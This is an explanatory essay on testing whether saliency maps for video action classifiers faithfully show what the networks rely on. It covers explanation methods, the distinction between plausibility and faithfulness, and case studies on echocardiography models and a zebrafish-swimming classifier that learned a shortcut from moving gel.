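# Do highlighted frames show what a video classifier relies on? Testing the faithfulness of video explanations

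## Video classifiers and the maps that explain them

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short sequence of frames and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "playing tennis" or "opening a door". Training sets millions of internal weights, but people can't tell from reading them why a particular video received its label. A saliency map is an attempt to explain a single prediction. It assigns an importance score to each region of each frame, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the video, with warm colours for high scores. People use these maps to decide whether to trust a classifier, and sometimes to learn from the classifier what distinguishes two kinds of movement.

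A clip is the sequence of frames that the network receives as one input, stored as an array with four axes: frame, height, width and colour. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a network that takes eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.2 million numbers. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In the formulas below, $x$ is the clip and $f(x)$ is the network's score for the label being explained.

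A static cue is evidence for a label that is visible in a single frame, such as a tennis court, which suggests tennis even in a photograph. A temporal cue, such as direction, order or speed, exists only across frames. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone picking up an object and someone putting it down. The first video played backwards becomes the second. Because the two videos contain the same frames in a different order, the labels cannot be distinguished from any single frame, or even from all the frames without their order.

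How much a network needs temporal cues depends on the videos. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer that compares regions within a frame but never across frames. On Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips of human actions, it reached 76.9% accuracy, against 78.0% for their best version that also compared regions across frames. On Something-Something V2, whose labels include "pushing something from left to right" and the same action from right to left, the figures were 36.6% and 59.5%. High accuracy on Kinetics is therefore rather weak evidence that a network uses motion.

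### How networks combine frames

Of the four designs in common use, only the two-stream network receives motion directly as input, in the form of optical flow. For each point $(u,v)$ in frame $t$, optical flow gives a displacement vector $d_t(u,v)$ from that point to its position in frame $t+1$. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, stacked the horizontal and vertical components of $L$ consecutive flow fields into an input with $2L$ channels. One network classifies a single colour frame, a second classifies the flow stack, and the system combines their softmax scores, in the simplest version by averaging. For the pair above, the vertical component of the flow has opposite signs for the rising and falling object, so a single flow field contains the direction. A two-stream network needs two saliency maps, one for the colour frame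 and one for the flow.

A 3D convolutional network takes the frames themselves as input. A convolution slides a small filter over an image and records how well each patch of pixels matches the filter's weights. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) extended the $N \times N$ filters of an image network to $N \times N \times N$, so that one filter can respond to an edge that moves upwards over several frames. They initialised their network, I3D, from a trained image classifier by copying each flat filter $N$ times along the time axis and dividing the weights by $N$. A filter copied this way gives the same response whether its frames run forwards or backwards, so any sensitivity to direction must come from later training on video.

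Video transformers, TimeSformer among them, cut each frame into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels there are 196 in a frame and 1,568 in an eight-frame clip. The network turns each patch into a vector that also encodes its place and time, and then updates the vectors layer by layer through attention. For every patch $p$ it computes a query $q_p$, a key $k_p$ and a value $v_p$, and the weight that patch $p$ gives to patch $r$ is

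$$\alpha_{p,r} = \mathrm{softmax}_r\left(\frac{q_p \cdot k_r}{\sqrt{D}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weighted sum of the values feeds the patch's new vector. One extra vector, the classification token, gathers information from the whole clip, and the last layer computes the label from it. Comparing every patch with every other takes 1,569 comparisons per patch. The "divided" version first compares a patch with the same location in the other frames and then with the rest of its own frame, which takes 206.

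State-space models replace these comparisons with a running summary. VideoMamba, from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, lines up all the patches in one long sequence and updates a hidden state $h$ at each step:

$$h_n = A h_{n-1} + B x_n, \qquad y_n = C h_n.$$

Here $n$ counts patches rather than frames, and $B$ and $C$ depend on the patch being read, so the network can keep some information and drop the rest. The network scans in both directions, and the scan order that worked best in Li and colleagues' tests covers one whole frame before the next. Computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, whereas with full attention it grows with the square of that number. On 64-frame clips, Li and colleagues report that the network runs six times as fast as TimeSformer and uses a fortieth of the memory.

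### The families of saliency method

Most saliency methods began with still images. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, collects their formulas. Nearly all of them apply to video if the index $i$ runs over positions in every frame instead of just one frame.

The simplest method takes the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$: how much the score would change if each input value changed a little. It costs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$, though. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as some input value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score owes everything to that input. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x_0$, usually all zeros (a black clip),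 to the real clip:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla_x f\big(x_0 + a(x - x_0)\big)\,da.$$

In the toy case it returns 1, the full rise in the score. In practice a program evaluates the gradient at evenly spaced points, so using fifty points takes about fifty times as much computation as the plain gradient.

Class activation maps work on the network's internal feature maps instead of its pixels. A feature map $A^k$ is the grid of responses of one filter, and Grad-CAM, the most popular method of this family, weights each map by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

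$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{t,i,j}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of positions in the map. This is cheap, since the backward pass usually stops at the last convolutional layer, but the result is coarse. At that depth I3D has reduced a 64-frame clip to eight time steps of 7 by 7 positions, and interpolation has to fill in the frames between them. There is a further catch for anyone who wants to know *when*. A unit this late in I3D can draw on 99 frames, more than the clip contains, so the time step at which it responds need not be where its evidence lies. Transformers have no convolutional feature maps, and practice differs: Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, a comparison of explanation methods for video, left Grad-CAM out for TimeSformer as incompatible, whereas Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient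 Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, reports Grad-CAM results on that very network.

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_{m} w_{mj}}\,R_j.$$

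A unit with relevance 0.9 whose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 passes back 0.6 and 0.3, so the total stays the same from layer to layer (biases aside). Deep Taylor Decomposition gives rules of this kind a derivation. It treats $R_j$ as a function of the activations below it, picks a root point $\tilde a$ at which that function is zero, and approximates the function by a first-order Taylor expansion around it, so that input $i$ receives

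$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{\tilde a}\,(a_i - \tilde a_i).$$

Different root points lead to different rules. For layers whose inputs are never negative, a standard choice gives the proportional formula with only the positive weights, so every score in the resulting map is zero or higher. Producing a map takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but each type of layer needs its own rule, and some transformer layers fit the scheme badly. *Emoception* (2026), a study of a video transformer that predicts changes in players' arousal from gameplay footage, describes the computation needed to adapt relevance propagation directly to its network as prohibitive.

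A transformer computes attention weights in a single forward pass, and attention rollout uses them to estimate importance. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix, because every patch also carries its own vector forward, then rescales the rows and multiplies the matrices together to trace how information reaches the classification token. The resulting map does not depend on the label, so it is the same for "picking up" and "putting down" and cannot explain why the network preferred one to the other. Later variants therefore weight the attention by the gradient of the chosen label's score, which requires a backward pass. *SoccerLens* (2026), a study of soccer video classifiers, does this for transformers with divided attention. It computes relevance over space for each frame separately from relevance over time for each position.

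Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. They change the clip and watch the score. Occlusion replaces one region at a time and records the drop, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the clip without region $i$. LIME removes random sets of regions, writes $u_i = 1$ for each region it kept and $u_i = 0$ for each it removed, and fits a linear model $f \approx \sum_i w_i u_i$; the weights $w_i$ are the map. (Shapley values, from game theory, average a region's contribution over all the sets it could join.) RISE also draws random masks $m$, and scores a region by the average result when that region stayed visible:

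$$\mathrm{RISE}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big].$$

Learned masks replace random search with optimisation. Gradient descent looks for a mask, with 1 for "kept" and 0 for "removed", that lowers the score as far as possible while it removes as little as possible:

$$\min_m \; f\big(\tau(x, m)\big) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1,$$

where $\tau$ carries out the removal and $\lambda$ sets the price of removing more. Every step of that search is another forward and backward pass.

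These methods are all slow. Fel says RISE needs about 8,000 forward passes for one image. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used only 200 to 1,200 per video by dividing each clip into coarse regions (for RISE, four steps in time by 7 by 7 in space). By comparison, Grad-CAM took under five seconds in their timings on the networks that could run it. Methods that remove parts of the input must also replace them with something, and the score depends partly on what they use.

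### From a map to one score per frame

A map over an eight-frame clip at full resolution holds about 400,000 scores. To say which frame mattered, someone has to reduce them to eight. The frame score is usually the sum or the mean of the map over the frame, which give the same ranking when all frames are the same size, but some people take the maximum instead. The choice can change the answer. Take three frames of four regions each:

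| Frame | Region scores | Sum | Maximum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | **0.9** | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | **1.6** | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8, −0.8, 0.7, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | **2.8** |

Frame 2 has the highest sum because moderate scores cover the whole picture, while frame 1 has the highest maximum because of its single hot spot. A case like frame 3 arises only with methods that give negative scores to regions that count against the label. Its scores nearly cancel in the sum, but ignoring the signs puts it first. Each rule measures something slightly different about the same map, and none is the correct one, so a paper that reports "the most important frame" without naming its rule has left out part of the method.

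A frame score also does not show what kind of evidence the frame supplied. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) give the example of a kitchen robot whose classifier recognises "put-down plate". The classifier may depend on the look of the plate or on the downward movement, and a single map does not separate the two. They therefore learn two masks at once, one over pixels and one with a single number per frame. When the frame mask drops a frame, the method replaces it with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which stops the motion but leaves the objects in view. On datasets with separate labels for object and action, the object label is meant to shape the pixel mask and the action label the frame mask. The separation is only partial. Vasu and colleagues found that the object label influenced the frame mask about as strongly as the action label did (a median ratio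 of 1.23), so even this frame score does not measure motion alone.

Suppose a map for a video of someone picking up a cup gives its highest score to frame 5. Frame 4 may be almost the same picture, so the network could return the same label with frame 5 removed. Frame 5 on its own also cannot show whether the cup is moving up or down. Wijayasingha found a clip of "approaching something with your camera" for which two frames were enough to preserve the prediction, one with the object far away and one with it close. The approach lies in the difference between those two frames. In cases like these, it is unclear what it would mean for the top-scored frame to be the one the model relied on.

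## Plausible and faithful explanations

A saliency map is plausible if it matches what people expect the evidence to be, and faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on. A tennis coach can judge plausibility by watching a clip with the heatmap laid over it, but can't judge faithfulness that way, because the overlay doesn't show how the network uses the clip.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, called on researchers to keep plausibility and faithfulness apart when they evaluate explanations. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, since that standard may be unrealistic, and proposed treating it as a matter of degree. For example, TimeSformer takes in about 1.2 million numbers, and a list of frame scores reduces its behaviour on them to eight. This inevitably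 loses information, so on a strict reading every such list is unfaithful, and the term no longer distinguishes good lists from bad ones. It is more useful to ask whether one list reflects the network's behaviour more closely than another, and on which clips.

### What it means to rely on a frame

Saying that a network relied on frame 5 means that its output would have been different if frame 5 had been different. This claim is counterfactual, so studying the original clip and its map isn't enough to test it, and the clip has to be changed and run through the network again.

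Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence, meaning its softmax probability for the label in question, and let $S$ be a set of frames, or of regions within frames. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the clip with $S$ replaced by something uninformative, and $x_S$ for the clip with everything except $S$ replaced. Let $\tau$ be the confidence below which the network would return another label (0.5 if there are only two). For a clip with $f(x) \ge \tau$,

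$$S \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{\setminus S}) < \tau, \qquad S \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_S) \ge \tau.$$

Removing $S$ is the same operation as keeping only the rest, so $S$ is necessary exactly when the rest is not sufficient.

A frame can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a tennis court is visible in all eight frames of a clip and the classifier's confidence is 0.95. Any one frame on its own gives 0.90, and removing any one frame gives 0.94. Every frame is then sufficient and none is necessary. Now suppose a network recognises "approaching something" only by comparing a distant view with a near one, and the clip has one frame of each. Both frames are necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. A single score per frame cannot represent both properties when they differ. For the tennis clip, every score should be near zero if the map measures necessity, but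 high if it measures sufficiency. A claim that a map is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the change to the clip whose effect the scores are supposed to predict.

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, a saliency method for still images, use both ideas in graded form. They measure how far confidence rises above that of an empty baseline image $x_b$ when only a part of the picture is visible, and how far it falls when that part is hidden:

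$$f(x_S) - f(x_b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

They reason that an important part should raise the output when shown and lower it when hidden. One variant of their method adds the rise and the fall. A single frame of the tennis clip would get about 0.90 for the rise (with the baseline at zero) and 0.01 for the fall, so the sum would hide the fact that the network doesn't need that frame.

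### Maps that look wrong because the model is wrong

Suppose two networks both classify a clip of a tennis serve as "playing tennis" with confidence 0.95. Replacing the player lowers network A's confidence to 0.20 and network B's to 0.94. Replacing the court instead lowers A's confidence to 0.93 and B's to 0.15. There are two possible heatmaps, one bright on the player and one bright on the court.

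| | Explaining network A, which needs the player | Explaining network B, which needs the court |
|---|---|---|
| Map marks the player's serve | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
| Map marks the lines of the court | Implausible and unfaithful | Implausible but faithful |

The map is identical across each row, but whether it is faithful changes. It remains equally plausible because the viewer's idea of tennis is the same.

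A map that marks the court for network B is a good explanation, even though it looks like a failed one, because the network has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is about. Englebert and colleagues describe a real case from still images, in which the map for a model trained to detect fractures in X-rays highlighted the plaster cast rather than a break in the bone. That is among the most useful things a map could show a hospital. A laboratory that compared ten saliency methods and kept the one whose maps its doctors liked best would lose this information, because selecting for plausibility works against any method that highlights the plaster.

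The plausible but unfaithful map does harm in a different way, by making network B appear to rely on the player, so nobody looks for a problem.

### The argument from looks

People nevertheless often infer faithfulness from plausibility, and the inference is more reasonable than it may sound. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give an early example for video. Their classifier was a support vector machine rather than a neural network, and it took motion vectors as input, which record how each block of pixels moved. For a clip that it correctly labelled "sit-up", they used relevance propagation to make a map, which was brightest around the person's upper body. They comment that this "makes perfectly sense", since that is where the upward and downward movement is. Relevance was also higher in the frames where the person moved up or down, so they conclude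 that the method identifies when the relevant action happens as well as where.

Medical researchers argue in the same way. *Efficient deep learning-based automated diagnosis from echocardiography with contrastive self-supervised learning*, a study of heart ultrasound, uses Grad-CAM maps in part to "rule out reliance on spurious shortcuts". In *Automated detection of neonatal pulmonary hypertension in echocardiograms*, the maps were bright on the left atrium, the root of the aorta and the wall between the ventricles. The paper explains how the disease can change each of these, and concludes that the maps highlight structures that matter for the model's classification.

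Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model classifies new clips accurately.
2. It could not do so without using the real cue.
3. The map marks the real cue.
4. So the map reports what the model uses.

The argument is fairly strong in its best case. This would be a dataset of "picking up" and "putting down" clips with the same people, objects and rooms, where every clip also appears reversed under the opposite label. Only the direction of movement distinguishes the labels, so a model with 95% accuracy has to use it. If a map then highlights the hand and the cup while the cup is moving, in clip after clip, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The sit-up classifier partly resembles this case, because its input didn't include the colour of a gym mat or a wall, so it had to use something in the motion.

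Even here the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the map might highlight the cue for reasons unrelated to the model. A plain drawing of the motion vectors, made without any classifier, would also have been bright on the upper body during a sit-up. The restriction to motion makes it likely that the model used the right cue, but it also leaves very few other places for a map to be bright.

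Inferring from a model's accuracy that it relies on the real cue is usually the weakest step. TimeSformer, for example, hardly needed motion to do well on Kinetics-400. A few pages before the sit-up heatmap, Samek and colleagues describe a system that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were at lower risk, which was true in the data because doctors supervised them more closely. Samek and colleagues also cite findings that models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in the features they use.

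Accuracy is also an average over many test clips, while a map explains one prediction. A model that is right nine times out of ten may be right on a particular clip for an unusual reason. Test clips also often come from the same source as the training clips and may contain the same shortcuts.

The map marks a region that can contain more than one possible cue, such as the appearance and the movement of the plate in the kitchen robot's video. In the ultrasound study meant to rule out shortcuts, the researchers took the maximum over time at each pixel, which reduced a 32-frame clip to one still heatmap. That heatmap can show that the relevant region contains a valve, but not whether the network used the valve's movement or its appearance. A viewer's approval may also be weak evidence that a map is faithful. The newborn study gives a physiological reason for each bright structure, but a cardiologist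 could probably have supplied one for most other parts of the heart.

A map that stays steady over time looks more plausible, but steadiness isn't reliable evidence that it is faithful. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) compares how much Grad-CAM maps shift from frame to frame in networks that outline the heart. Maps from some intermediate layers shifted much more than maps of the final prediction. The researchers point out that the usual frame-by-frame measures can't distinguish real change in the network's features from an unstable explanation. A map that shifts a lot might therefore be more accurate than a steady one.

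Englebert and colleagues defend visual assessment for a different reason. They used deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-scored pixels and track the classifier's confidence, but they warn that the altered images no longer resemble natural ones. They therefore argue that the test scores should never replace visual assessment, which "remains the golden standard". Their warning is fair, but a flaw in these tests doesn't make visual assessment valid, since looking at a map involves neither changing the input nor running the network again.

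In their own X-ray example, a map bright on the bone would have counted as evidence that the model worked properly, while the actual map, bright on the plaster, counted as evidence that the model relied on a shortcut. Neither result would have counted against the map. Looking at a map can raise a good suspicion about the model or show that the map is too blurred to be useful, but it can't show that the map is unfaithful.

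### Agreement with human annotations

Localisation measures put a number on what the viewer does by eye. A person draws a box around the object or the action, or marks the frames in which a step takes place. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the box, and the result is the share of hits over many clips. Intersection over union compares whole areas. With $M$ the set of positions where the map exceeds some threshold and $B$ the set that the person marked,

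$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}.$$

The same formula works on frames. If an annotator marks frames 10 to 20 as "lifting" and the map's highest scores fall on frames 14 to 24, the two sets share 7 of the 15 frames they cover together, so the IoU is 0.47. Comparisons of video methods such as REVEX also include localisation scores.

Neither measure contains $f$, so although the map came from the network, the score doesn't measure whether the map correctly shows what the network uses. In the tennis example, the map on the player scores perfectly for both networks, and the map on the court scores zero for both, including the network that needs the court. So these measures assess plausibility. Englebert and colleagues, citing earlier work, make the related point that an object's outline need not match the features that decide its label. A network might need only the racket, and a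 faithful map would then score poorly against a box around the whole player. Agreement with a box is evidence of faithfulness if the experimenter knows independently that the network uses what is inside it, but ordinary annotations don't supply that knowledge.

### Overlap and reliance measured together

How far plausibility and reliance diverge in practice is an empirical question, and Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured both on the same networks. The networks estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out in one beat:

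$$\mathrm{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}.$$

The output is a number instead of a label, so Han and Kim recorded how far the estimate moved, whereas a study of classifiers would record a fall in confidence. They used Grad-CAM to explain R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, and gradient-weighted attention to explain VideoMAE, a transformer. Both networks take 32 frames. The main data were the 1,276 adult test videos of a public collection, in which experts had traced the ventricle in two frames, one when it was fullest and one when it was emptiest.

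Han and Kim's overlap score compares the map with the expert's annotation. It is the fraction of the map's bright area inside the expert's tracing, divided by the fraction for random maps under the same procedure (0.164 for adults). VideoMAE scored 3.55 times chance and R(2+1)D 4.20 times. The VideoMAE score needs some caution because the raw overlaps listed for three of its training runs average about 0.50, which is 3.0 times 0.164.

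Their ablation concerns the model. They filled the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture, in every frame, and recorded how far the estimate moved. Then they did the same to a control region of equal area, because any patch of scrambled pixels may disturb a network a little. The dependence on the ventricle is the difference,

$$u = |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}| - |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{control replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}|.$$

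They also replaced the bright part of the map outside the tracing, in case the network used something the experts had not outlined. Repeating the random fills in two independent batches gave a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98, so noise in the fills is unlikely to explain the results.

| | Overlap with the tracing (times chance) | Effect of replacing the ventricle (times control) | Cases where neither region moved the estimate | Overlap in those cases (times chance) |
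|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% | 3.39 |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% | 2.42 |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% | 2.42 |

Overlap ranked the two networks correctly, but it differed by only 18% between them, while their dependence on the ventricle differed by a factor of three. It ranked adults and children incorrectly, since the map agreed better with the tracing on children even though the network depended less on the ventricle for them. Within a single network, overlap was a poor predictor of dependence in individual cases. The probability that a case with strong dependence on the ventricle had higher overlap than a case without strong dependence was 0.52 for VideoMAE, which is close to chance, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D.

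Even in those 62% of cases, the maps fell on the ventricle at more than three times chance, and some of them may still be faithful. The ablation tests whether the model needs a region, and Han and Kim's procedure replaces the ventricle and the bright region around it separately. If each carries enough information for the estimate, replacing either one alone changes little. They found the same effect across frames. When they replaced the ventricle only in the two frames with a tracing, the other 30 frames made up for the loss. The effect was no larger than that of the control (0.0173 against 0.0182), and 95% of cases seemed to depend on neither region.

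Ejection fraction is defined by just two moments, so a cardiologist would expect a map to be brightest there, but the two traced frames received 0.985 times the score that an even spread over the clip would give them. In an earlier version of the paper, Han and Kim covered short groups of frames in turn. The groups with the two moments accounted for only 1.05 and 1.15 times their even share of the total effect in the two networks. They conclude that the flat map correctly reflects a network that makes little use of those moments, which would make it a real case of an implausible but faithful map. The evidence for this is moderate, because the rank correlation between the map's scores over time and the measured effects was 0.32, and a map that spread its scores evenly regardless of the network would have been just as flat.

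That earlier version also described the maps as "strongly faithful in space" because their overlap with the expert tracing was 3.0 to 3.8 times chance. By the definitions above, this overlap measures plausibility. In the same version, Han and Kim ran an adult-trained network on children. The correlation between its estimates and the reference values fell by a third, to 0.57, but the overlap only fell from 3.76 to 3.48 times chance, so the heatmaps would have looked about as convincing as before.

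## The swimming zebrafish case

Zebrafish larvae start hunting by sight when they are about five days old. They swim towards prey straight ahead with small beats of the tail, and turn towards prey to the side by holding the tail in a J shape. Larvae also swim when there is nothing to catch, usually with much wider beats. Biologists call each short burst of swimming a bout. In *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, Semmelhack, Donovan and colleagues (2014) looked for the part of the brain that recognises prey. They set larvae in agarose, a gel that holds the head still, and cut the gel away from the tail. They filmed the tail at 300 frames per second while the larva watched a moving dot on a small screen or, in other experiments, had live prey in the dish. On average, the tail swung by 17% of its length in prey bouts and by 48% in spontaneous ones.

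To count prey bouts objectively, the researchers trained a support vector machine (SVM) on five measurements of the tail, such as its greatest curvature. On 369 clips labelled by experts, it reached 96% accuracy in cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each fifth of the data after training it on the rest. When they destroyed a small visual area of the brain with a laser, the time that larvae spent on prey bouts fell to 40% of its earlier level. An SVM of the same kind counted the bouts, so this finding depends on a classifier that responds to the tail. Unlike an SVM that receives only tail measurements, a neural network that receives the video can also respond to other things in the dish.

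### The network and its accuracy

In *Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs*, Breier and Onken (2019) trained a two-stream CNN on the same recordings and used heatmaps to find out what it had learned. They cut out 1,214 clips of 150 frames, or half a second, each starting 15 frames before the tail began to move. Of these, 56.1% showed spontaneous bouts and 43.9% showed prey bouts. They positioned every clip so that the back of the swim bladder was at the middle of the left edge. They left out the head before training because the network could have used a hunting larva's eyes as a shortcut to identify prey bouts.

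Their network follows Simonyan and Zisserman's two-stream design. The spatial stream receives a single grey frame. For the temporal stream, they picked 86 of the 150 frames at random, never skipping more than two in a row, and computed the optical flow from each selected frame to the next. The resulting 85 flow frames each have a horizontal and a vertical component, which makes 170 channels. The classifier averages the log-probabilities of the two streams. They turned each clip into 144 inputs by choosing the frames in eight ways, shifting the crop to nine positions, and using each version both as it was and flipped top to bottom. They divided the data into 38 files and used 28 for training, 4 for validation and 6 for the final test.

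| | Spatial stream alone | Temporal stream alone | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, fitted again on these clips | – | – | 90.2% |
| Network used for the first heatmaps | 82.2% | 94.4% | 95.96% |
| Best network before the correction | 81.4% | 96.6% | 96.69% |
| Best network after the correction | 82.1% | 95.8% | 96.32% |

Breier and Onken report that their final network beats the SVM by 6.12 percentage points, but the two were tested on different clips. The tail-tracking software that supplies the SVM's measurements worked on only 953 clips, and 15% of those, about 143, made up its test set. The network's six test files hold about 190 clips, judging by their share of the total. A single clip therefore changes the network's accuracy by about half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between the two best networks. Each recording also contained several bouts, and the shuffling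 they describe could have put bouts from one larva into both the training and the test files. If so, a cue peculiar to one recording would have raised the test accuracy as well.

They made the heatmaps with Deep Taylor Decomposition, the form of relevance propagation described earlier, applied to each stream separately. The software returned empty maps for 1,578 of the 3,420 inputs. They compared the remaining 1,842 inputs with the full set on class balance, errors and confidence, found no difference, and continued with those maps. The check was reasonable, but losing 46% of the maps to an unexplained fault is not ideal.

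### Three readings of the maps

In the average map for prey bouts, relevance lay on the trunk, the part of the tail nearest the body. It followed the edges sharply, and the tip was almost dark. In spontaneous bouts, it spread over a wider area. Breier and Onken infer that the network relies on how steady the trunk is, with a calm trunk indicating a prey bout. This fits earlier research they cite, in which hunting larvae stabilise their heads to aim at the prey. They also infer that the network's features differ greatly from the SVM's, most of which draw on the tip.

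These inferences go well beyond the maps, which show only where relevance falls. Steadiness, width of swing and number of beats can all be read from the same location. Averaging may also favour the trunk, because the base of the tail is in the same position in every clip while the tip moves, which spreads any relevance at the tip over a large area. Breier and Onken note that many flow frames don't show the tip, which is small and fast. A network can't use what is missing from its input, so the low relevance at the tip may reflect the flow algorithm more than anything the network learned about tails. The contrast with the SVM is also less sharp than they suggest. One of the SVM's five measurements is the maximum tail angle, which Semmelhack and colleagues define by the tail's centre of mass, and this depends partly on the position of the trunk.

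The temporal stream's average map for spontaneous bouts had another bright area in the top left corner, where there is no tail. This area was missing from the map for prey bouts and from the spatial stream's map. Breier and Onken traced it to the agarose gel, which seemed to move whenever a larva swam spontaneously but not when it hunted. People can't see this movement in the video. Breier and Onken conclude that the network based a significant number of its "spontaneous" answers mainly on the gel. They call these "Clever Hans" predictions, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

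Nobody knows why the gel moved. Breier and Onken speculate that the experimenters tapped the dish to make the larvae swim. But Semmelhack and colleagues say that spontaneous swims happen without any stimulus, and they mention no tapping in their account of the behavioural experiments. The larva may have shaken the gel itself, since its tail swings nearly three times as far in a spontaneous bout. The gel's movement would then be a side effect of the behaviour, but still not the movement that biologists want a classifier to measure.

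Breier and Onken also sorted the "spontaneous" answers by confidence and averaged the maps in groups of 104. In the more confident groups, more of the relevance lay on the tail. They take this as a sign that the network had learned real tail features and didn't depend entirely on the gel. But a vigorous swim could raise both the confidence and the amount of flow on the tail, so the pattern doesn't show that the tail features produced the confidence.

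Their remaining interpretation concerns time. Most of the relevance fell on flow frames 7 to 46 out of 85, and the first seven frames received the least. Because each clip starts shortly before the bout, they infer that the network focuses on the frames that matter, and count this as further support for the view that it recognises characteristic movements. Like their earlier argument, this one relies on the explanation looking plausible.

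### Painting over the corners

To remove the shortcut, Breier and Onken painted white squares of 85 by 85 pixels over the upper and lower left corners of every 256-by-256-pixel frame and retrained the network. The new average map for spontaneous bouts had all its relevance on the tail. Accuracy was 96.32%, and they write that removing the artefacts "ensured the validity of predictions".

The retraining showed that a network can classify these bouts about equally well without the corners. The claim that the original network relied on the corners is an inference, and retraining can't confirm it, because it produces a different network with different weights. If the original network had ignored the gel and the map was simply wrong, the retrained network would still have reached about 96%, and its map would still have been dark in the corners, since a white square contains no movement to mark.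 If the original network had instead needed the gel for half of its "spontaneous" answers, the retrained one would have had to learn more from the tail, and could again have reached about 96%. The networks may also have differed in more than the squares, since the one behind the first maps had a learning rate ten times that of the best corrected network.

A direct check would keep the original network and paint over the corners only at test time. Let $f$ be its confidence in "spontaneous", $x_{\setminus C}$ a clip with the left corners painted white, and $x_{\setminus D}$ the same clip with equal squares painted over the right corners, as a control like Han and Kim's. The extra effect of the left corners is

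$$\Delta = f(x_{\setminus D}) - f(x_{\setminus C}).$$

If the network relied on the gel, $\Delta$ should be clearly positive for spontaneous bouts whose maps have a bright corner, and close to zero for prey bouts. Breier and Onken report no such test, and nobody appears to have published one since.

The zebrafish clips suit this test unusually well. In optical flow, a white square is a patch without movement, and if the gel stays still in prey bouts, the network was trained on clips with still corners. The spatial stream could keep the original frame. A small $\Delta$ would be harder to interpret, because a network that uses the gel might still get the right answer from the tail alone. It would then help to copy the corner flow from a spontaneous bout into a prey bout. If confidence in "spontaneous" rises, the network responds to the gel.

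Even the retrained network could have used the movement of the agarose to classify bouts, although Breier and Onken say it no longer could. A strip 86 pixels high remains on the left edge between the two squares, where the trunk comes out of the gel. In prey bouts the relevance lay at the very start of the trunk, so some of the relevance that seems to come from the fish could come from the gel beside it.

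### What a single frame gives away

The spatial stream reached about 82% accuracy from one frame, compared with about 56% for always answering "spontaneous". A single frame doesn't show speed, order or steadiness, so the task has a strong static cue. The cue is most likely the bend of the tail, because a frame with the tail far out to one side is good evidence of a spontaneous bout. Lighting or the shape of the cut gel could also help, especially if the same larvae appear in the training and test files. The corners are probably not the explanation, since the spatial stream did just as well after retraining with white squares.

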